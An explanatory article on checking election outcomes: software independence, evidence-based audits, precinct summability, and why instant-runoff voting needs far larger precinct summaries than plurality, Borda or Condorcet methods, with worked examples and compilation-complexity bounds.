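# Checkable election outcomes: precinct summability, risk-limiting audits and the auditing of AI systems that aggregate public input

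## What makes an election outcome checkable?

Election verification is the study of how people who trust neither the officials nor the machines can confirm that the declared winner really won. It draws on statistics, computer science and the theory of voting rules. Much of the modern work is a response to events in the United States. The disputed presidential election of 2000 led to the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after which electronic voting machines spread widely (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *A Declaration of Software Independence*). Early machines kept no paper record, so a software fault could change the result and leave no trace.

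Secrecy makes elections harder to check than most other counts. A bank customer can compare each line of a statement with her own receipts, but an election office has to break the link between voter and ballot, so nobody can later ask each voter whether her recorded vote is right. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) describe elections as having a unique mix of security and privacy requirements, since the public must be convinced of the result while the votes stay secret. A related difficulty arises when an AI system condenses thousands of public submissions into one result, because the contributors see the result but not how it was produced.

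A precinct is the smallest unit in which voters cast ballots or officials count them, and for which officials publish totals. The outcome of an election is who won, or which seats went to whom, not the exact vote totals.

### From paper to declared winner

Errors can enter before a voter marks the ballot. Officials decide who is eligible and which version of the ballot each voter receives, and a voter given the wrong version votes in the wrong contests. A badly designed ballot can lead people to overlook a contest or mark too many candidates. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) describes these faults and most of those that follow.

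When a voter fills in an oval by hand, the mark necessarily reflects what she did. Such marks are also easy to read. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate election, with 2.4 million votes, the state's canvassing board could not interpret about 1 vote in 10,000, and the scanners agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen that prints the ballot for the voter. A bug or a hacker can make it print a different choice, and only the voter can notice. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not look at the printout, while the rest looked for 3.9 seconds on average at a ballot with 18 contests. In a controlled experiment they also cite, researchers had the device alter one vote on every ballot, and 7% of the participants noticed.

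Georgia's touchscreens print both readable text and a QR code. The scanners count the QR code, which voters cannot read, so voters who check the text are not checking what the scanner counts. State officials do read the text when they audit. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (2026) that legislators voted in June to delay a ban on counting from QR codes from 1 July 2026 to January 2028. Georgia election officials say there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the system's flaws to alter a result.

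The scanner's software then reads each paper ballot and produces a cast vote record (CVR), the voting system's electronic record of the choices it read from that ballot. The software may misread a mark, or an attacker may have replaced the software. Malicious code can reach even machines kept off the internet, because before each election staff load a file of contests and candidates from a memory card or USB stick. Paper jams can also drop or duplicate ballots, and staff sometimes scan a box twice or forget one. To catch such mistakes, officials need a ballot manifest, a list of where all the paper is and how many ballots each container holds. They have to compile it without relying on the voting system's own count, which would contain the same mistakes.

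The software computes precinct totals from the CVRs, and a central office combines them. At that stage, someone can mistype a number, leave out a precinct or alter the database. Many machines print their totals when the polls close, and anyone who collects the printouts can redo the addition. Appel and Stark note that this checks only how the totals were combined and cannot detect a machine that printed false totals.

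Finally, software or a clerk applies the voting rule to find the winner. Some rules only require comparing two numbers, but others take many rounds, and a program can depart from the law in any of them. Meanwhile, people can lose, swap or add paper ballots in storage, so any later check of the result against the paper is only as reliable as that storage.

### Four voting rules and one small count

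The voting rule determines which totals matter. In an example with 100 voters and three candidates, 40 voters rank them A, B, C; 35 rank B, A, C; 15 rank C, A, B; and 10 rank C, B, A.

Plurality counts only first choices and elects the candidate with the most. A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25, so A wins.

The Borda count gives points by position. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A receives 130 points, B 120 and C 50.

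Pairwise methods compare candidates two at a time. The pairwise matrix is a table that shows, for each ordered pair of candidates, how many voters rank the first above the second. Here 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A, while A and B each beat C by 75 to 25. A candidate who beats every other candidate, as A does here, is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Sometimes there is none, because A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Condorcet methods differ in how they resolve such cycles.

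*Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how votes are counted in instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans call ranked-choice voting. Each ballot counts first for its top choice. The candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated, and each of those ballots moves to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until one candidate is left. A ballot that lists no remaining candidate is exhausted and stops counting. Officials can do this by hand with piles of paper, as they do in most contests for Australia's lower houses.

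With the 100 ballots above, the counters make piles of 40, 35 and 25. C's pile is the smallest, so they split it by second choice, and 15 ballots go to A and 10 to B.

| Candidate | First count | After C's removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 55 |
| B | 35 | 45 |
| C | 25 | removed |

A wins 55 to 45. All four rules agree on these ballots, though they can disagree on others. They also differ in what they require from each precinct. People counting a single precinct can't tell which candidate will be eliminated first across the whole contest, so they don't yet know which second choices will matter.

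### Reproducible, exact or right

Suppose a scanner misreads six of the ballots marked C, A, B as C, B, A. After C's removal, A has 49 votes and B has 51, and the system declares B elected. If officials publish the CVRs, anyone can run them through independent software and will again find B ahead by 51 to 49, so the count is reproducible even though the wrong candidate has won. Appel and Stark reject electronic re-tabulation as an audit for this reason, writing that relying on the voting system's own records "amounts to asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty".

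If the scanner misreads only one of those ballots, the result is 54 to 46, so the totals are wrong but the winner is still correct. An error can even change the order of elimination without changing the winner. If the scanner misreads six of B's first-choice ballots as votes for C, B has 29 and C has 31, so B is eliminated instead of C. B's 29 ballots then go to A, who wins 69 to 31.

Checking an election outcome can mean asking whether the same data give the same answer again, whether the totals are exact, or whether the right candidate won. Machine tallies of hand-marked ballots are rarely if ever perfect, as Jamroga and colleagues note, so requiring exact totals would fail almost every election, including those with the right winner. Reproducibility is too weak a test because it assumes the cast vote records are correct. It can also be the wrong test when the rule involves chance. If software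 breaks a tie at random, a second run may properly elect someone else, and observers of a single run cannot tell whether the choice was fair. Jamroga and colleagues suggest moving such choices out of the software, for example to a public coin toss.

The standard of proof should address the remaining question, which is who won. In a paper election, the correct winner is the one a full and careful hand count would show, provided that the paper is a complete and intact record of the votes.

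### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a minimum requirement for meeting that standard in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, a draft written for the committee that was developing US voting-machine guidelines. They call a voting system software-independent if software faults or tampering that nobody has noticed can never alter the outcome in a way that nobody could detect. The definition allows for undiscovered faults in the software, but it requires that any fault that changes the outcome leave detectable evidence.

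Rivest (2008) gives a thought experiment for testing whether a voting system is software-dependent. It is if an adversary who can secretly replace any program in the system could change the outcome without fear of detection. The adversary need not be realistic, because she also represents ordinary bugs that testing missed. A paperless touchscreen machine fails the test because it holds no record that the voter has seen. Optical scanning of paper ballots passes because people can count the ballots themselves. Some cryptographic systems also pass because they let voters and observers detect lost or altered votes mathematically.

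Rivest thinks officials cannot rely on testing the software instead, because finding every error in a large program is practically impossible on an election budget. Running trial votes on a machine during the election can also miss malicious code, because a conspirator among the real voters could signal to the code that it is no longer under test. Even if officials prove that a machine runs the certified version, that version may have errors. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He also distinguishes a strong form of the property, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again, from a weak form, in which they can only detect it.

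Software independence is now part of the US federal standard. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission adopted the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) 2.0 on 10 February 2021, and its *Major Updates of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* lists software independence among the additions. The guideline also covers hardware faults. Voting equipment is changing slowly. In CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), Appel writes that every machine states and counties bought before 2025 met only older standards, which had very weak security requirements. In 2025 he examined, for Texas, the first system certified to VVSG 2.0 and found it much better designed, with a few flaws.

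The definition of software independence leaves a good deal open. Jamroga and colleagues tried to write it out formally and found that it makes sense only relative to a stated set of audits. In their notation, P[S] is the voting system with correct software S, P[S′] is the same system with altered software, v is the votes, and a is an audit that returns true or false. One of their stronger versions requires that, for every S′, every v and every run of P[S′] on v, either P[S] could have produced the same result from v, or a returns false with probability greater than some fixed p₀.

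The definition includes p₀ because a very weak check would satisfy the original wording. Suppose auditors compare a single random ballot with its scan. If software has altered 2% of the scans, they have a 2% chance of noticing, so the fraud is detectable but will probably go unnoticed. Jamroga and colleagues also have to require that the audit never reject a correct run, because otherwise an audit that rejected every run would qualify.

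Researchers disagree more sharply over who should detect errors. Rivest counts ballot-marking devices as software-independent, on the assumption that enough voters check the printout, and says that more voter education might be necessary if the assumption proved false. Appel and Stark calculate that if a hacked device switches 5% of the votes in a contest and voters catch the changes at the experiment's 7% rate, about 1 voter in 285 complains and corrects her ballot, while the other 4.65% of votes are still stolen. The 7% comes from one experiment, and more careful voters would reduce the theft. But even a careful voter cannot prove which name she touched. Officials cannot distinguish her complaint from a mistake or a lie, and they are unlikely to rerun an election because of it. Appel and Stark therefore prefer two stronger properties. A system is contestable if it always yields public evidence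 of trouble when a software fault has changed the outcome, and defensible if officials can always produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct.

### Evidence-based elections

A software-independent system makes it possible to check an election outcome, but the definition does not require anyone to do so. Rivest notes that an optical-scan system is software-independent even if nobody audits the ballots. In 2012, Stark and Wagner addressed this gap with the principle of evidence-based elections, which holds that officials should find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they have. Jamroga and colleagues add that officials who cannot produce this evidence should admit it.

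*A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarises the proposal with the slogan "Evidence = auditability + auditing". Auditability comes from a strongly software-independent system. Auditing has two stages, and the first, the compliance audit, checks whether the paper ballots can be trusted. Staff check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the total cast, spoiled and left over, and that no polling place returned more ballots than it has signatures in its register. They also inspect seals, custody logs and surveillance video. Comparing the paper ballots with the reported outcome makes sense only after these checks. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for auditing individual ballots without exposing voters, states that after a failed compliance audit, even a full hand count gives no assurance about how people voted. Appel and Stark warn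 that an audit of untrustworthy paper ballots could replace a correct winner with a wrong one.

Stark and Wagner criticized the American reliance on certifying equipment in advance and thought required audits would do more for accuracy. Appel's recent case for certified machines is compatible with this. Better machines should produce fewer wrong counts, but a certificate issued years earlier is no evidence about the count on a particular night. Appel also asks for sound custody and strong audits alongside the new equipment.

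As evidence for an outcome, precincts can publish totals for anyone to add up, if the voting rule allows it, or officials can check a random sample of the paper ballots by hand, as they do in risk-limiting audits. Cryptographic systems instead publish encrypted ballots with proofs that the count is correct, so they do not rely on trusted paper, although *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) acknowledges that any chain of evidence requires some assumptions.

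## Why can some voting rules be counted precinct by precinct?

Officials can count an election precinct by precinct if each precinct can reduce its ballots to a short list of numbers and the sum of those lists determines the winner. Voting reformers call a rule with this property summable. Electowiki's *Summability criterion*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, states the requirements in terms of arrays, meaning lists or tables of numbers. Each ballot must map to an array. The addition must be associative and commutative, so that the grouping of ballots and the order in which precincts report don't affect the total. The sum for all ballots must determine the winner without any other information.

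The last requirement limits the size of the array. With n candidates and V voters, the array may take up at most c·n^k·log V bits, where c and k are constants for the rule. The log V factor is there because larger totals need more digits. A rule is first-order summable if k = 1 is enough, second-order summable if it needs k = 2, and non-summable if no k is large enough. Without this limit, every rule that treats voters alike would be summable, because a precinct could always publish one total for each possible ranking, which for ten candidates means 3,628,800 totals for the complete rankings alone.

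Under plurality, a ballot is a list with a 1 for the chosen candidate and a 0 for everyone else. Approval voting, in which a voter may mark any number of candidates, uses the same kind of list with a 1 for each candidate marked. A Borda ballot lists points instead. Bernhard and colleagues include Borda and approval among the methods that let voters express a lot but are still simple to tally by addition.

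Other rules need a table of counts from each precinct. In Bucklin voting, if no candidate has a majority of first choices, the counters add in the second choices, then the third, until one does. Each precinct therefore reports how many voters put each candidate at each rank. Pairwise methods use a matrix in which a ballot that ranks A above B adds 1 to the cell in row A and column B. For ten candidates, the matrix holds 90 numbers.

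In a hypothetical election, two precincts have 13 voters each. In precinct 1, 4 voters rank the candidates A>B>C, 6 rank them B>A>C and 3 rank them C>A>B. In precinct 2, the same three rankings have 4, 3 and 6 voters, respectively.

| Published totals | Precinct 1 | Precinct 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choices for A, B, C | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 9, 9 |
| Second choices for A, B, C | 9, 4, 0 | 9, 4, 0 | 18, 8, 0 |
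| Third choices for A, B, C | 0, 3, 10 | 0, 6, 7 | 0, 9, 17 |
| Borda points for A, B, C | 17, 16, 6 | 17, 10, 12 | 34, 26, 18 |
| A over B, B over A | 7, 6 | 10, 3 | 17, 9 |
| A over C, C over A | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |
| B over C, C over B | 10, 3 | 7, 6 | 17, 9 |

Anyone can now work out the result under each rule from the last column. A wins under Borda with 34 points. Under Bucklin, no candidate has the 14 first choices needed for a majority, so second choices are added. This brings A to 26, B to 17 and C to 9, and A wins. A is also the Condorcet winner. Plurality ends in a tie between B and C.

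A candidate earns one Borda point for each rival ranked lower on a ballot, so A's 34 points are also the sum of A's row in the matrix, 17 + 17. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (Tuynman and Mathieu, 2026) relies on this property to design statistical tests for opinion polls. It considers only rules whose winner can be determined from the matrix, such as Borda and the Schulze method, a Condorcet method.

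### Winning every precinct and losing the election

Under IRV, if precinct 1 is counted alone, C is eliminated, C's three ballots go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. If precinct 2 is counted alone, B is eliminated, B's three ballots go to A, and A beats C by 7 to 6. But when the precincts are counted together, A has only 8 first choices against 9 each for B and C, so A is eliminated first. A's ballots all go to B, who beats C by 17 to 9. B therefore wins overall even though A wins each precinct. Combining the rounds from the two separate counts doesn't give the overall result either, because A was not eliminated in either of them.

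A campaign site for range voting, in which voters score each candidate, gives an example with the same pattern under the title *Example to demonstrate why IRV cannot be counted in precincts*. Strictly, such examples demonstrate a failure of consistency. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) uses H. P. Young's definition, under which a rule is consistent if a candidate who wins in two separate groups of voters always wins in the combined group.

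Pairwise methods fail this test too. *Example of Condorcet Non-additivity*, from the same site, shows this with 15 ballots in two districts. The first district has 3 voters for A>B>C, 4 for B>C>A and 3 for C>A>B, so A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 7 to 3 and C beats A by 7 to 3. The Schulze method resolves such a cycle by comparing chains of pairwise results, each as strong as its weakest result. B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 7, against 6 for A's direct win over B. B also ranks ahead of C, so B wins the district. In the second district, 2 voters rank A>B>C and 3 rank B>A>C, so B wins again. But when the ballots are pooled, A beats both B and C by 8 to 7 and wins the election. The count is still summable, because each district can publish its matrix of pairwise totals, and adding the two matrices gives the totals that make A the winner.

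Consistency is the stricter property. McCune and Wilson report that Young proved that only positional scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, satisfy consistency together with a few uncontroversial conditions. These rules need at most one number per candidate.

McCune and Wilson tested how often IRV fails in 304 American elections with precinct data. They reduced each election to its last three candidates and searched for a way to divide the precincts into two groups so that a losing candidate would have won each group. They found such a division in 9 of the 304 elections, or 3%. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland's District 4, Nick Resnick won in a single precinct and also in the other fifteen combined, but he lost the election. The search allowed any grouping of precincts, including ones that make no geographical sense, so 3% is a high estimate of how often voters would find the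 result strange.

With three candidates, three first-choice totals and six matrix entries are enough to find the IRV winner, although McCune and Wilson also conclude that precincts must send in the number of ballots with each ranking. The summed first choices show who is eliminated first. IRV then becomes a contest between the remaining two, and the summed matrix holds the result of every such contest. In the example above, A is eliminated first and B then beats C by 17 to 9.

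### Why four candidates are different

Suppose only two people vote in one precinct. Of the 16 voters elsewhere, 5 rank the candidates ABCD, 5 rank them BACD and 6 rank them CABD, in order of preference.

If their ballots are DABC and DCBA, D has the fewest first choices overall and is eliminated. One ballot moves to A and the other to C, which leaves A with 6, B with 5 and C with 7. B is eliminated next, its five ballots move to A, and A beats C 11 to 7.

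If the two ballots are DBAC and DCAB instead, D again goes out first, but now one ballot moves to B and the other to C. A then has 5, B has 6 and C has 7. A goes out next, its five ballots move to B, and B beats C by 11 to 7.

In both cases, the precinct has two first choices for D and the same pairwise matrix, because both voters prefer D to everyone else and split one to one on every pairing of A, B and C. No formula that uses only these totals can elect A in one case and B in the other. Any Condorcet method elects A both times, because A beats every rival across all 18 ballots. Publishing the precinct's totals for every rank would distinguish these two cases, since both voters rank B third in the first case and A third in the second. But other sets of ballots would share even that longer summary and still produce different IRV winners. Theorists who study compilation complexity, the smallest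 number of bits that can stand in for part of the votes, have confirmed that no array of polynomial size works for IRV.

The cause is that the order of elimination determines which later choices IRV uses. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) defines a ballot's signature as the list of candidates it counts for under a given order of elimination. If E is eliminated first, followed by D, C and B, then the ballots CEDAB and CABDE have the same signature. Both count for C and then for A, because E and D are already out when C is eliminated. If C were eliminated first, CEDAB would move to E and CABDE to A. A precinct that knew the order could discard every choice that will never matter, but the order depends on totals from every precinct.

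A rule can eliminate candidates in rounds and still be counted precinct by precinct. Baldwin's method, which a page from Angelo State University describes, removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round and then recalculates the scores for those who remain. Each new score is the sum of a candidate's matrix entries against the remaining rivals, so officials can run every round from one matrix. IRV instead depends on how many ballots rank a candidate above all the remaining rivals at once, which officials cannot work out from totals for pairs.

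Precincts could publish in advance the number of ballots each candidate would hold for every possible set of remaining candidates. Electowiki mentions this option but notes that the number of totals still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of candidates. With n candidates, each precinct would have to publish n(2^(n−1) − 1) totals, which is 5,110 for ten candidates and more than 10 million for twenty.

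### Counting in precincts with instructions from the centre

Precincts can count IRV locally if headquarters tells them after each round which candidate to eliminate. With ten candidates, each precinct sends ten totals, then nine, and so on down to two. That makes 54 numbers, fewer than the 90 in a pairwise matrix, although Electowiki describes it as more data than the other methods need. De Panafieu and colleagues find a similar pattern when voters answer questions in rounds. In the worst case, the number of bits each voter must send grows as (log n)² under IRV and as n log n under Borda. IRV can thus require less information than Borda when it is collected over several rounds, even though IRV requires far more when each precinct can report only once.

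Rob Richie, a leading American advocate of IRV, pointed in 2008 to Ireland's presidential elections as proof that the exchange works. According to him, 43 counting centres report to a national office that tells them what to do next, and they finish counting more than a million ballots in less than a day. The range-voting site replies that this is central counting spread over several rooms. It adds that a close elimination, even between two candidates with 1% of the vote each, may depend on late absentee ballots or disputed marks, and that every location must then wait before continuing.

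Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), each counting centre can publish its totals for every round after the count, and anyone can add them up. But those totals are useful only for the order of elimination that headquarters announced. If officials find a missing box, its votes may change an early elimination. The later totals then describe rounds that should never have taken place, so staff have to go back to the ballots. Under a summable rule, officials only need to add the box's array of totals to the sum.

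### A criterion from the reform movement

Opponents of IRV developed the summability criterion. Russ Paielli recalled on the Election-methods mailing list, a forum for voting reformers, that he had first defined it for a reform website without limiting the size of the array. The point, he wrote, was that "plurality, Approval, and Condorcet all pass but IRV fails". He had since realised that IRV also passes if the array is large enough. Daniel Bishop replied that the criterion was still useful and proposed a limit of c·n^k. When Paielli asked whether the constant c was necessary, Bishop gave the example of an invented rule that needs n² + n numbers, slightly more than the n² allowed when k = 2 and c = 1.

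So the size limit was added to the definition to exclude IRV. But computer scientists routinely separate polynomial from faster growth, so the limit is not arbitrary, and the four-candidate example holds whatever anyone's motives were. Wikipedia's editors deleted its article on the criterion in 2009, but Electowiki kept a copy. In March 2009, Kristofer Munsterhjelm restated the idea without arrays on the Election-methods mailing list. In his version, a precinct condenses its ballots into a chunk of data that gives the same result as the ballots, and any two chunks combine into another such chunk.

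Campaigners for rival rules now use summability as an argument. STAR Voting promotes a method in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. The method is summable because its array consists of the total scores and the pairwise matrix. The group overstates the problem with IRV when it claims that nobody can report meaningful results for any subset of ballots. First choices under IRV add up like plurality votes, and they settle the contest whenever one candidate has a majority of them. A candidate had such a majority in 68 of the 132 real three-candidate elections that McCune and Wilson collected.

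Robert Bristow-Johnson, a critic of IRV who prefers a Condorcet method, presented the criterion to Vermont's legislature in testimony on 13 April 2023. In *The Performance of Ranked Choice Voting in Burlington, Vermont* (2023), he argued that IRV had failed the city in 2009, when Bob Kiss was elected mayor although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. He acknowledged that IRV had elected the Condorcet winner in the other 36 of the 37 elections listed. His companion handout, *Precinct Summability* (Vermont Legislature), replaces the polynomial limit with a practical test, under which a rule fails if it needs more totals than a polling place could feasibly publish on election night. The first three columns of totals below are his, and the last applies the formula for sets of remaining candidates.

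| Candidates | Plurality | Pairwise | IRV, one total per possible ballot | IRV, totals for every set of remaining candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 205 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 1,236 | 186 |

The handout's IRV figures include ballots that rank only some of the candidates. They are correct as counts of possible ballots, but they overstate how many totals a precinct would have to publish when there are four or more candidates. Posting 186 totals for a single contest would still be far more work than posting six. A precinct would need only nine totals for a contest with three candidates.

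## How small can a precinct's summary be?

For an IRV contest with ten candidates, 5,110 totals from each precinct are enough, but a shorter list may also be enough. To find the minimum, theorists work out a voting rule's compilation complexity, the fewest bits that can summarize the ballots already counted and still let officials find the winner once the rest arrive. *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea with practical cases in mind. Votes from citizens abroad may arrive days after the others, and a district may count its own ballots and send only the results to a ministry. Voters can check a district's results if party delegates watch the count and newspapers print the figures, but a list with a number for every possible ranking would be too long to print.

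### Interchangeable piles of ballots

Two piles of V ballots each, P and Q, are equivalent under a voting rule if, for every pile R of further ballots, P and R together elect the same candidate as Q and R together. A fixed order of the candidates breaks any ties.

Suppose pile P has four ballots ranked ABC, and pile Q has two ranked ABC and two ranked ACB. The piles are equivalent under plurality, because each gives A four votes, but not under Borda. Adding three BCA ballots to P makes B beat A by 10 points to 8, whereas adding them to Q leaves A and B tied at 8 points, and an alphabetical tie-break elects A.

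If all possible piles of V ballots fall into g equivalence classes, the shortest summary takes log₂ g bits, rounded up to a whole number.

That many bits are enough because the precinct can number the classes and send the number of the class its ballots belong to. Headquarters then picks any pile from that class, adds the ballots from elsewhere and applies the rule. The winner is the same even if the precinct's real pile was different, because the two piles are equivalent.

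A summary of b bits is not enough if b is less than log₂ g. The precinct can then send only 2^b different messages, fewer than the g classes, so two piles from different classes must share a message. Because these piles are not equivalent, some set of further ballots gives them different winners. Headquarters receives the same message and the same further ballots in both cases, so it names the same winner in both and is wrong in one.

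Nobody would publish a class number, since it would mean nothing to a voter. The theorem is useful because it shows that the number of classes for a rule determines the fewest bits a precinct's summary can use, however the totals are arranged.

### Plurality totals are already close to the minimum

Under plurality, two piles are equivalent exactly when every candidate has the same number of first choices in both. If the totals match, adding the same ballots to both piles always gives the same result. If they differ, some candidate A has more votes in one pile, P, than in the other, Q. Both piles hold V ballots, so some other candidate, B, must have fewer votes in P than in Q. Write P(A) and P(B) for their votes in P, and add V − P(A) + 1 ballots for A and V − P(B) ballots for B to each pile. With P, A has V + 1 votes, B has V and nobody else has more than V, so A wins. With Q, A has at most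 V votes and B has at least V + 1, so B wins.

For example, suppose the ten ballots in P split 5, 3 and 2 among A, B and C, and the ten in Q split 4, 4 and 2. The recipe adds six ballots for A and seven for B. A then wins 11 to 10 with P, and B wins 11 to 10 with Q.

The number of classes is therefore the number of ways to divide V ballots among n candidates, which is the binomial coefficient "V + n − 1 choose n − 1". For 1,000 ballots and ten candidates, the minimum is 72 bits. Ten ordinary totals of ten bits each take 100 bits, only 28 more than the minimum. In general, the minimum is on the order of n log(1 + V/n) + V log(1 + n/V).

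Similarly, two piles are equivalent under Borda exactly when every candidate has the same number of points in both. The total number of points is known, so the precinct can leave out one candidate's score, and each of the others is at most V(n − 1). This gives an upper limit of about (n − 1) log(V(n − 1)) bits, or 119 bits for the same precinct.

### Why Condorcet methods need the whole matrix

A similar argument shows that every Condorcet method needs at least the full pairwise matrix. Suppose the matrices of P and Q differ, and more voters rank A above B in P than in Q. Let a be the number of voters in P who rank A above B. Add V + 1 − a ballots that rank A first and B second, and a ballots that rank B first and A second. These V + 1 new ballots are a majority of the total, so A and B both beat every other candidate. With P, exactly V + 1 of the 2V + 1 voters prefer A to B, so A is the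 Condorcet winner. With Q, at least V + 1 prefer B to A, so B is the Condorcet winner. Every Condorcet method must therefore elect A with P and B with Q.

For a method that uses only the matrix, such as Schulze's, a precinct also needs to report nothing else. The matrix takes at most n(n − 1)/2 · log(V + 2) bits, because the number of voters who prefer A to B fixes the number who prefer B to A. Fewer bits may be enough, because some matrices cannot occur. For example, if two of three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, at least one of the three must prefer A to C.

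This makes the possible matrices difficult to count. In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2010), Xia and Conitzer found small errors in the original proofs of the lower bounds for Borda and Condorcet methods. Their corrected proofs leave the bound's order of magnitude unchanged for Borda. For Condorcet methods based on the matrix, the corrected proofs confirm that the minimum summary size grows as n² log V if ballots sufficiently outnumber candidates.

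A majority graph is a diagram with an arrow from A to B if a majority prefers A to B. Officials need only this graph to name the winner of a finished count under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. But *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) proves that the majority graph cannot be the minimal summary of any voting rule.

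Their proof starts from the fact that equivalent piles stay equivalent when officials add the same ballots to both, since any later ballots just make the addition larger. Suppose pile P has three ballots that rank A above B, while pile Q has two that rank A above B and one that ranks B above A. Both piles have the same majority graph, with an arrow from A to B. If officials add two ballots that rank B above A to each pile, A leads by 3 to 2 in P, but B leads by 3 to 2 in Q. If the majority graph were some rule's minimal summary, P and Q would have been equivalent before the addition, so they would still have the same graph after it. Their graphs now differ, so the majority graph cannot be any rule's minimal summary.

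The same reasoning shows that the minimal summaries of any two precincts determine the minimal summary of their combined ballots. Munsterhjelm's version of the summability criterion requires this, but every rule that treats voters alike meets the requirement.

### What a precinct must report under IRV

Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first choices and elects whichever of them more voters prefer. Chevaleyre and colleagues proved that its minimal summary consists of the first-choice counts and the pairwise matrix. If two piles of ballots have different first-choice counts, adding the same ballots to both can send different candidates to the runoff. If their matrices differ for some pair of candidates, the added ballots can bring that pair to the runoff and make the result depend on the difference.

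With three candidates, IRV is the same rule as plurality with runoff, so the nine totals that are enough for such a contest are also the minimum. They contain the same information as the count of each ranking that McCune and Wilson ask for, because each count can be calculated from the totals. For instance, a voter who ranks A above B has either put A first or put C first and A second, so subtracting A's first choices from the number of voters who rank A above B gives the number of CAB ballots. In the first precinct in the earlier example, that is 7 − 4 = 3.

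With more candidates, the minimal summary for IRV is larger than the matrix but smaller than a count of every ranking. Chevaleyre and colleagues (2026), crediting earlier work, describe it as a table that records, for every candidate x and every set A of other candidates, the number of voters who rank x above all of A. That number is x's vote total when only x and the members of A remain, so the table is essentially the list, described earlier, of totals for every set of remaining candidates.

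These entries distinguish the two pairs of ballots in the earlier four-candidate example. The first pair, DABC and DCBA, includes one ballot that ranks A above both B and C, and the second pair includes none. After D is eliminated, that one ballot decides whether A or B is eliminated next.

With ten candidates, each has nine rivals, who form 512 possible sets, including the empty one. The table therefore has up to 10 × 512 = 5,120 entries. The earlier formula gives 5,110 because it leaves out the ten entries for the empty set, which only repeat the number of ballots. If every voter ranks all the candidates, the piles in each round add up to the number of ballots, so a precinct could leave out one total for each set of remaining candidates, which would still leave 4,097 entries.

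| Rule | What the minimal summary records | Entries with ten candidates | Growth in bits when V is very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | First choices for each candidate | 10 | n log V |
| Borda | Points for each candidate | 10 | n log V |
| Bucklin | How often each candidate appears at each of the top six ranks | 60 | n² log V |
| Condorcet methods based on the matrix | Pairwise matrix | 90 | n² log V |
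| Plurality with runoff | First choices and pairwise matrix | 100 | n² log V |
| IRV | Voters who rank x above all of A, for every x and A | up to 5,120 | at most n · 2ⁿ log V |
| Modal rule | Ballots with each complete ranking | 3,628,800 | n! log V |

Bucklin needs only the top six ranks because the count never goes further. By the sixth rank, each ballot has named six of the ten candidates, so the average candidate appears on 60% of ballots and at least one must have a majority. The modal rule elects the candidate at the top of the most common complete ranking. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that this rule needs a count of every ranking.

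IRV's table grows exponentially with the number of candidates, which is slower than the factorial growth in the number of possible rankings, the figure critics of IRV often quote. Going from ten to eleven candidates multiplies the number of rankings by 11 but only slightly more than doubles the table, to 11,264 entries. With 20 candidates, the table has about 10 million entries, and there are about 2.4 billion billion possible rankings.

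Exponential growth is still enough to make IRV fail the summability criterion. Chevaleyre and colleagues leave the exact number of bits to later work, but a short counting argument gives a lower limit. For any candidate x, adding and subtracting entries in the table gives the number of voters who rank exactly a given set of candidates below x. With rivals B, C and D, for example, the number who rank x above B but below C and D is the entry for {B}, minus the entries for {B, C} and {B, D}, plus the entry for {B, C, D}. With ten candidates, there are 512 possible sets below x, and the voters can be split among them in any way. The summary must therefore distinguish at least as many cases as a plurality count with 512 candidates. For n candidates the number is 2^(n−1), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

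In a small precinct, however, the table is longer than the list of ballots. A complete ranking of ten candidates fits into 22 bits, so 1,000 ballots take 22,000 bits. A table of 5,120 totals, at ten bits each, takes more than 51,000 bits. The table becomes shorter at about 2,800 ballots. Either file is tiny for a computer, so the practical difficulty with IRV is how much people can post on a wall, read aloud or check by hand.

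### When headquarters knows how many ballots are missing

The bounds so far assume that any number of further ballots may arrive. Xia and Conitzer also consider a count in which officials know that exactly u ballots are missing. If u is zero, they need to keep only the winner's name. Suppose A has 10 plurality votes, B has 3 and four ballots are missing. B cannot catch up, and could not even if it had 5 votes now, so officials can raise B's total to 5 without changing the outcome. They can then subtract 5 from both totals and store 5 for A and 0 for B. No stored number needs to exceed u + 1.

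The size of the summary then depends on the number of missing ballots and no longer on the number already counted. It grows as n log u for plurality and as n² log u for Copeland's rule. When officials know both numbers, using whichever method gives the shorter summary is roughly the best they can do for most common rules.

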